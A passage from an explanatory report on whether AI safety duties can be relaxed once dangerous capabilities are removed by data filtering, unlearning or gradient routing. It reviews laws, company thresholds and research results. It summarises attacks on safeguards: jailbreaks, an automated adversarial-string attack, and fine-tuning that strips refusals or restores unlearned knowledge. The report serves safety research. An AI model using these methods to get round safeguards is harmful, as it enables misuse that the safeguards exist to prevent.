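# Reducing AI safety duties after dangerous capabilities are removed or sealed off

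## Why safety duties depend on what a model can do

Companies that build the most capable AI models have safety duties, some set by law and others by policies that the companies publish and promise to follow. Many of these duties exist because a model may have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Researchers have developed ways to remove such a capability from a model, and ways to seal it off by confining it to a part of the model that the developer can switch off or withhold. Where these methods work, some of the duties no longer serve their purpose, and a regulator or the company might reasonably relax them.

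No law or technical standard seems to address this idea separately. Parts of it appear in exemption clauses, in the thresholds companies set for themselves, and in the technical literature on removing knowledge from models.

### Weights, training and who holds the model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. During pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including knowledge of subjects as different as cookery and virology. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and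 to teach it to decline certain requests. Engineers cannot simply delete a capability, because it comes from training and is not written as a line of code.

A developer's options for dealing with a dangerous capability after release depend on who has the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can screen requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, it can inspect the training examples first. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can fine-tune it without the developer's permission.

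### What brings a duty into force

Most company policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve such policies and found these thresholds in nine. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted set one threshold at a model able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some domains.

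OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels: High, for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the company wrote, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, even in many systems with strong defences, without a human directing each step. The designation required stronger safeguards, which use considerable compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging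 Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. She also reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the two levels may change.

Legislators have relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk text) imposes extra duties for general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). *California SB 53* (2025; AGORA legal archive copy) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of a frontier model includes no test of dangerous capabilities.

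The case for measuring training compute is that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that many of the added capabilities have harmful as well as useful applications. People also rely more heavily on more capable models, which raises the stakes if those models fail. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. However, *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, on the AI Act Service Desk's site, describes it only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

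Training computation is a poor proxy for dangerous capabilities once a developer has removed them. Suppose a developer strips every paper on dangerous viruses from its training data and then trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model may be useless to a bioterrorist, but it is still a frontier model under California's SB 53. Erasing the knowledge after training would raise the count, because SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The EU recital counts computation used to enhance capabilities, which seems to exclude erasure, but erasure does not lower the total there either. The EU text leaves more room for argument, because computation creates only a presumption, and some laws exempt models without dangerous capabilities.

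Both laws use computation to decide who has safety duties, but they impose those duties because of harms that depend on what a model can do. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The EU act ties "systemic risk" to a model's high-impact capabilities.

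### The duties

The laws and the company policies share many of the same duties. The EU lists its duties in *Article 55* (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

| Duty | What the developer must do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model for dangerous capabilities, including by attacking it | Article 55 requires adversarial testing; nine of the twelve policies that METR compared set out when or how often to evaluate |
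| Weight security | Protect the weights from theft and tampering | Article 55; SB 53; eleven of the twelve policies |
| Misuse safeguards | Make it hard to use the model for harm | All twelve policies; Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks |
| Monitoring | Watch for misuse, incidents and failing safeguards after release | Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents |
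| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities when something goes wrong | SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" |
| Documentation | Write down and publish how the company manages the risk | SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model |

California also bases some duties on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments.

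### Refusing, blocking and being unable

Safeguards rarely eliminate a risk. The risk that remains after a developer applies them is called residual risk, and it includes the chance that a safeguard fails or that someone undoes it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that company policies typically assess this risk in two stages. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, checks how well they work, and decides whether the residual risk is low enough to go ahead.

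The Forum sorts safeguards into five families. Two operate outside the model: one controls who may use it and what it may connect to, and the other supports wider defences such as screening of DNA orders. The remaining three are easiest to tell apart by following a single request, such as one asking a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

- Under *behavioural alignment*, the developer has trained the model to refuse. The knowledge is still in the weights.
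- Under *detection and intervention*, a separate program, often a smaller model known as a classifier, reads the request or the draft answer and blocks it. Here too the underlying model could have answered.
- Under *capability limitation*, the model has nothing useful to offer. The developer has left the relevant documents out of the training data (data filtering), or has used further training or editing to erase what the model had learned (unlearning).

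Refusal is the most fragile of these safeguards. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, can rephrase a forbidden request or break it into harmless-looking steps. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning can also remove refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen examples. Classifiers do better against some attacks, but a patient user can spread a request over several innocent-looking questions or several accounts. Because a classifier runs beside the model, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the classifier out.

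*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares refusal with inability, using the open-weight model Yi-34B. The original model refused to answer a question about making influenza more virulent and another about exploiting a web browser. An automated attack then added a short string of apparent nonsense to each question and kept altering the string to get the model to answer. The original model started to answer in fewer than 50 steps, while a copy that had gone through unlearning was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. The attack worked on the original by bypassing its refusal to reach an answer the model could already give, but it reached no such answer in the unlearned copy.

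That experiment tested one attack on two questions, and the researchers called it qualitative. They had also changed only three of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and conceded that their method may hide knowledge more than erase it. When they applied the method to a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on hacking material, its score on cybersecurity questions recovered. The fine-tuning text covered the subject they had tried to erase, so the test cannot distinguish surviving knowledge from relearned knowledge. The difference hardly matters to someone who holds an open-weight model. Still, the Center for AI Safety's summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* says that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", which is more than these experiments establish. If a model no longer shows a capability but its weights still hold it, the capability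 has been suppressed rather than removed, though the two can look identical from the outside.

A user can also overcome a model's inability, even a hosted model's, by pasting the missing knowledge into the prompt. The Forum lists this as a weakness of capability limitation, and adds that a model may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones it still has. In mid-2025 the Forum reported that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment, because they could implement and assess these more reliably.

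It is unclear where removal belongs in the two-stage process. The Forum classes it as a mitigation, which puts it in the second stage, when the model has crossed the threshold and the developer is reducing the risk. But a developer could also test the altered model, find that it falls below the threshold, and conclude that the duties never arose. Company wording does not settle this. Google DeepMind, in the passage METR quoted, defines its critical levels by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". If data filtering counts as a mitigation, that definition refers to an unfiltered model, which the developer may never have trained. Microsoft's policy gives its lowest weapons rating both to a model that "does not respond" to questions about such attacks and to one that offers only public information. A model that refuses could therefore get the same rating as one that cannot help,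 until someone finds a jailbreak.

### A yardstick for hazardous knowledge

Someone has to measure a capability before saying that it is gone. The most familiar public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which gave the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues its title. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25%. In the paper, GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 82% on the biology questions and 55% on the cybersecurity ones.

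The questions test a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. The specialists who wrote them covered knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material, leads up to it or forms one component of it. The biology questions, for example, cover topics such as past weapons programmes and research on enhanced pathogens. Reviewers removed anything they judged sensitive, including 122 biology questions, which the researchers then used as a private check. A small model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions reflect the more dangerous knowledge, though it comes from one model and one subject.

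Li and colleagues argue that a model scoring near 25% on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. WMDP is therefore more useful for checking whether a capability has been removed than for proving that a model is dangerous. But it has flaws that matter when someone offers a low score as proof that a capability is gone.

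### From removal to lighter duties

Suppose a developer wants lighter safety duties for an assistant it plans to offer to the public. It first removes or seals off the dangerous capability. Then the developer, or preferably an outside tester, has to verify the result, which takes more than a short test. Verification requires elicitation, a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do with prompting, added tools and further training. That training includes relearning attacks, in which testers fine-tune the model to try to restore the lost capability. Some risk remains even after a good result, and someone has to estimate it.

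There is a case for lowering a developer's safety duties only once there is evidence that a dangerous capability is absent, and only for the duties that its removal has made less necessary. The developer must then keep monitoring the model, because new tools or later fine-tuning can supply what the initial training left out. If the capability returns, or the evidence for its absence no longer holds, the full duties must be restored (reversion).

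The developer may also keep a copy that still has the capability. Li and colleagues proposed giving ordinary users the unlearned model, while virologists and security professionals could apply for the unrestricted one and undergo checks on who they are and why they want it. The weights of the unrestricted copy remain worth stealing even if the public version is harmless.

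## Removing dangerous knowledge by data filtering and by unlearning

Data filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who later finds that the filter let too much through has to pay for pretraining again, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning works on a finished model and usually costs far less, but it may only suppress what the model learned. If so, an attacker only has to recover the knowledge, rather than teach it to the model from scratch.

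### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in enough detail to follow what happens to each document. The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and withheld text related to biological weapons from some of them.

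The filter first searches every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a blocklist that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and everything else. It scores each document, and the developer discards those above a chosen cutoff. Because the classifier reads only the flagged documents, running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. Filtering took about a day and a half in total on 80 specialised processors.

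During pretraining, which made up most of the training, however, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the filtered model, during a shorter final stage of training on more specialised text. There it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, cutting the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. A blocklist alone evidently discards a lot of harmless science, but the team accepted this because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

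O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer earns 46%, far above chance, so a model could do fairly well without knowing any biology. The team therefore made two stricter versions before testing. The first contains the 868 questions left after they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options side by side. Instead, the team checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question.

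The filtered models scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, an unlearning method. The team found no loss of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. However, the team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology test, and none of the models could compete with others of the same size.

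### Trying to put the knowledge back

To imitate someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through the same 24,453 documents. This took 10,000 steps (each one adjustment of the weights) and covered about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the unlearning methods the team used for comparison.

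The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a company might fine-tune a model on its own files. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model protected by circuit breaking could therefore disable the safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text than running the training. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. This would hinder an amateur more than a state weapons programme, which may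 already have such material.

The experiment also favoured the filter because the team built its blocklist from the documents they later used for the attack, which came from the project that wrote the test questions. The filter therefore closely matched the subject of the test. A developer who has to guess which knowledge will turn out to be dangerous has no such list to start from.

### Supplying the missing facts

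Filtering failed when the testers put the missing facts in the prompt. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. A model with both defences was also better than one with filtering alone at resisting direct interference with its internal calculations and prompts containing worked examples. But no defence or combination of defences worked when the team fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract.

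O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model. This is a fair answer for a weak model, which adds little to the paper itself, but it is less reassuring for a strong one, which might find and combine many papers that an amateur could not interpret. A test of what a model can do from memory is therefore poor evidence of what the same model can do with a search engine.

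### A lighter filter at Anthropic

Also in August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They scored each document with a classifier, discarded those above a cutoff and trained new models on the rest. They added other text so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples.

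Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Filtering can therefore reduce hazardous knowledge without obvious harm to other abilities, but this model had little of that knowledge to begin with and kept two thirds of its margin over guessing. It would be hard to justify lifting a safety duty on that basis, especially since Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge that was removed.

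Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on its own test and still make a poor filter. The most accurate method they compared was giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content and asking it to judge each document. That was too expensive for a whole training collection, so they scanned the collection with a much smaller model and tried Sonnet as a second check on what it flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect this happened because their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A developer who reports only a classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that the finished model lacks the knowledge.

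Chen and colleagues chose a cutoff that left harmless abilities intact, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. This probably explains some of the difference in their results, though their models and tests also differed. Other developers have published less. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result. Without those details, a regulator could give a developer little credit for the removal.

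### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A single document can contain both harmless and dangerous material. An article about growing vegetables without soil may include a sentence on *E. coli*, and a history of a war may describe a chemical weapon. A lenient filter leaves dangerous passages in, while a strict one removes text that is useful for training the model in other areas. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives this trade-off as a reason for gradient routing, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a removable part of the model.

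Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce the trade-off by removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. Models can learn from small fragments of text. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Because their own models were too small to show real dangerous capabilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove knowledge of medicine instead, while preserving knowledge of the neighbouring subject of biology.

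For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the researchers saw no decline in subjects outside biology and medicine.

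Those results suggest that filtering could have a larger effect on the much bigger models that companies now sell. In attacks, however, larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. Even the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance* are small by current standards, so applying any of these figures to a leading commercial model requires a large extrapolation.

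### How unlearning works

*K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, divides the methods into two families. Weight-based methods retrain the model. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, for example by altering the input or the model's intermediate calculations. Only weight-based methods can amount to removal. Inference-time methods may keep information out of the model's output while leaving it in place, and someone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention.

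The simplest weight-based method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to increase the model's error in predicting a text, rather than reduce it as ordinary training does. If done carelessly, this damages the model's other abilities, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on harmless text and must decide how to balance the two.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, works on the model's internal calculations instead of its predictions. When a model reads a passage, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many passages:

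‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here *f* is a passage on the hazardous subject and *r* is a harmless one. The model's activations at one chosen layer are *h*, and those of an unmodified copy are *h₀*. The vector *u* is a random direction, fixed at the start, and *c* sets how far to push along it. The first term measures how far the activations for hazardous text are from the arbitrary point set by *u* and *c*. Making this term small gives all hazardous passages roughly the same activations, whatever their content, so the later layers receive no useful information. That is why Li and colleagues' unlearned model produced gibberish under attack. The second term measures how much the processing of harmless text has changed, and α sets the weight of this term.

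Circuit breaking also tries to preserve the activations for harmless text. It trains the model until the activations for hazardous text are at right angles to the original model's, rather than sending them to a random point. This change is meant to scramble the information the activations carried. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking at six layers, using small trainable additions to the network called adapters.

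Distillation adds a step to unlearning. After applying unlearning to an existing model, the developer trains a new one, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. If the old model no longer expresses the hazardous knowledge, the new one has little chance to learn it, even if the old weights still hold it. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025, and Rathi and Radford report that the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that the demonstration covered only models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 fine-tuning steps. Training a new model also gives up much of the saving that makes unlearning attractive.

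Some researchers have tried teaching a model falsehoods about the dangerous subject, hoping it could no longer tell which facts were true. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous biology documents with errors and added the results to the training data of filtered models. This often raised the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarised the models with the subject and helped them exploit weaknesses in the test.

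### Hidden or erased

Li and colleagues' fine-tuning test did not show how much knowledge had survived unlearning and how much the model had relearned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate the two. They count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, even if the fact had been different. Formally, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), carry no information about the true answer, Y, so I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

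Nobody can check that condition directly, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with facts that cannot be inferred from one another. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, for example, does not help in guessing when *Pac-Man* came out. They first made a model unlearn a set of such facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. If the model could then answer questions about those 157, the information must still have been in its weights, because the retraining could not have taught the model those facts.

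The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. It covered three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on harmless text, and training on wrong answers. The sets of facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The analysis began with versions of each method that lowered the model's accuracy on harmless material by no more than 5%.

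In every case, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. The share of knowledge recovered could be somewhat lower, because the questions were multiple choice and some answers could be guessed. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, the unlearned one would have returned to about 62%, or roughly four fifths of the original's margin over guessing. That is still far too much to call the knowledge erased. Retraining recovered most of the historical dates even after Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on harmless questions fell to 25%. It also restored most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned model that Li and colleagues had released.

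Deeb and Roger had to correct their result for a fourth set of facts, the random birthdays of invented people, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered these facts as well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers found that some people appeared more than once with different birthdays. With the duplicates removed, recovery fell below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after retraining, so there was probably little left to recover after the first two methods.

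The correction did not change the findings for facts learned in pretraining, which matter most here because models acquire most of their hazardous knowledge at that stage. But it exposed a weakness in other research. If facts added by fine-tuning are easier to erase, a developer who demonstrates unlearning on invented facts may get a much better result than the same method would on real ones. Deeb and Roger tried only one set of invented facts, so they could not say how general the difference is.

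They also tested whether retraining could recover knowledge they knew was hidden. Using the birthdays again, they taught the facts to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the frozen layers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning, and retraining brought it back to 83%. Poor recovery would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different way that retraining on other facts does not undo.

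### Why filtering lasts longer

Training after pretraining seems to change how a model uses its knowledge more than what it has stored. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles gives good evidence for this, because it undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores. The models with circuit breaking must therefore have already had the hazardous biology knowledge rather than learned it from the articles, and almost any further training was enough to expose it. An attacker facing a filtered model has to find suitable text and teach the model the subject.

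Rathi and Radford saw the same contrast when they fine-tuned their models on medical papers. The RMU model began with much higher error on medical text, but its error dropped almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. Methods designed to withstand fine-tuning have not worked well either. Deeb and Roger tested one of them, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. After they had tried enough training settings, the protected model did as well as the original.

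Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got better results in *DETER* by unlearning during pretraining. They first filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the discarded documents. The model kept learning other subjects while the ascent steps repeatedly made it worse at predicting medical text. The table compares their results with those of the other two teams that measured durability.

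| Study | Largest model and subject removed | Measure of recovery | Result under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights; hazardous biology | Quiz scores | Filtered models resisted 305 million tokens, over ten times more than models with circuit breaking |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights; medicine | Error in predicting medical text | Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU; token removal took 13 times as many |
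| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion weights; medicine | Error in predicting medical text | Document filtering took 0.10 million tokens to undo; adding RMU raised this to 0.15 million, and adding gradient ascent during pretraining to 2.09 million |

All three teams found that filtering or other work during pretraining lasts longer than RMU or circuit breaking alone, but they disagree widely about how much longer. Part of the gap probably comes from how they measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and phrasing, well before it can answer hard medical questions. The small token count in *DETER* therefore does not refute the much larger one in *Deep Ignorance*. But a claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little unless the developer says what the attacker was trying to recover.

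Gradient ascent during pretraining required about 20 times as much work from the attacker as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. The attack still needed only 0.010% of the tokens used in pretraining, and every method in the study eventually failed. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack. Glarou and Jaggi used a harmless subject and small models, and caution that the trend may not extend to real hazards or larger models. Unlearning that survives a determined attacker remains a research goal. The *DETER* results suggest that progress towards it may require work during pretraining, which would make unlearning nearly as inconvenient as filtering.

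### Dangerous skills that are also ordinary skills

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge comes from a small and recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why their filter worked on precise scientific facts, while other teams found that removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. Rudeness and a willingness to go along with harmful requests do not depend on a few specialised documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

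Hacking does not fit that condition well. An attacker needs some specialised facts, such as how a particular intrusion tool works, and a filter could remove many of those. But finding an unknown security hole mostly means reading code closely and working out what it will do in circumstances its author did not foresee, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. Even WMDP's cybersecurity section includes questions like this, such as which inputs will make a short program return a given value. Deeb and Roger excluded these questions, which test a skill, from their experiment. They add that their method could not show whether a model had unlearned how to code, because a skill is hard to divide into independent facts.

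None of these filtering experiments tried to remove hacking ability, the capability that put Astra at OpenAI's Critical level. It is also one of the least promising candidates for removal. A developer could probably remove it only by making the model much less valuable as a programming assistant, which few customers would accept.

Weapons biology is easier to separate, but it overlaps with medicine. One WMDP question is about which kind of modified virus delivers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. This counts as hazardous knowledge because the technique could help someone alter a virus, but researchers developing gene therapies also need it. A filter that removes only explicit discussion of weapons would leave such knowledge in place, and a capable model might work out some of the missing steps from it. Removing the underlying science as well would give more assurance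 but make the model less useful to researchers and doctors.

### What legitimate users lose

The experiments with medicine show how much a model can lose when a filter covers a whole profession's subject. Rathi and Radford asked their largest models common health questions and had another AI model grade the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness at least tenfold. Some answers were mostly coherent but false, such as one describing dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Someone who relied on such a model for medical advice could be worse off than if it had refused to answer.

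Rathi and Radford therefore tried training the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models trained with token removal learned to do this about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a crude filter can inconvenience people who have no interest in the dangerous subject.

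Filtering and unlearning also weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, every method lowered performance on biology questions, and RMU lowered it most. Document filtering did the least harm, but it also removed the least medical knowledge. Average scores across dozens of school and university subjects can conceal such losses, because virology and toxicology, which few people depend on, make up a small part of any general test.

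The same conflict is sharper for specialised biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that their developers have often relied on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a model of proteins, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Both omissions make the models less useful to people who study viruses to treat or prevent disease. The results from language models may not apply to these systems, so accepting this loss does not by itself establish that the safeguard will last.

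A company that hosts its own filtered model can still give verified researchers some of the knowledge that was filtered out. Filtered models can use text supplied in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this ability. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only when a verified researcher is using it. This avoids creating a full version, meaning a copy of the model that still has the dangerous capability in its weights. Unlearning always begins with a full version, which the developer must either delete or protect from theft.

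## Sealing a capability in a removable part of the model

Suppose a company wants to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with advanced virology knowledge, and everyone else a model without it. With data filtering, the company would have to pretrain two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives this example and describes the cost as prohibitive for the largest models. Sealing is meant to produce both versions from one training run by directing the dangerous knowledge into a removable part of the network.

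Cutting the right part out of a finished model would be simpler than planning for removal before training, but it can disable a skill without erasing everything behind it. Ordinary training does concentrate some skills. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) disabled as few as five attention heads, the components that let a model relate one word in a passage to another. This lowered scores on a targeted skill, such as mathematics, by up to 60% and largely spared unrelated tasks. But those heads performed poorly by themselves, so much of the necessary processing happens elsewhere in the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly. Their own method chooses where to store the knowledge before training starts.

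### Gradient routing

Each step of training has two halves. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token of a text. In the backward pass, an algorithm traces the error back through the network and calculates the gradient, which shows how to correct each weight. Ordinary training corrects every weight. Gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights a given text may correct. In its simplest form, the change to a weight *w* after the model reads a text *x* is

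Δw = −η · m(x) · g

Here *g* is the gradient for that weight, η is the step size, and *m(x)* is the mask, a number the developer sets according to the text's label. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 leaves the weight unchanged. The mask restricts only weight updates, so every weight still contributes to the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A second network, which saw only the half reserved for 5 to 9, could redraw those digits but produced nearly the same image every time for 0 to 4.

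They then tried to remove one subject, forests, from a language model trained on children's stories. About a fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added spare neurons to some layers, routed the forest stories to those neurons during training, deleted the neurons afterwards, and repaired the damage with a little more training on other stories. When every forest story was labeled, filtering those stories out of the training data made the model more resistant to relearning the subject through fine-tuning than gradient routing did, but when some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did.

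Cloud and colleagues explain this with an effect they call absorption. Neurons that have learned about forests from labelled stories also respond to unlabelled stories about forests. These neurons already reduce the model's error on the unlabelled stories, so training does less to teach the subject to the rest of the network. In another experiment that fits this account, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's activations, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position.

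In the early version, however, general performance suffered in proportion to the amount of text routed. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed twenty tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small region and then deleted that region. Loss, the standard measure of a model's error in predicting text, rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology but by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. After a short repair and a brief attempt to restore the biology using two documents, the increases fell to 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on web pages. The remaining gap suggests that the deletion removed some knowledge of biology, but using only two documents to restore it is a very weak attack.

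### Selective gradient masking

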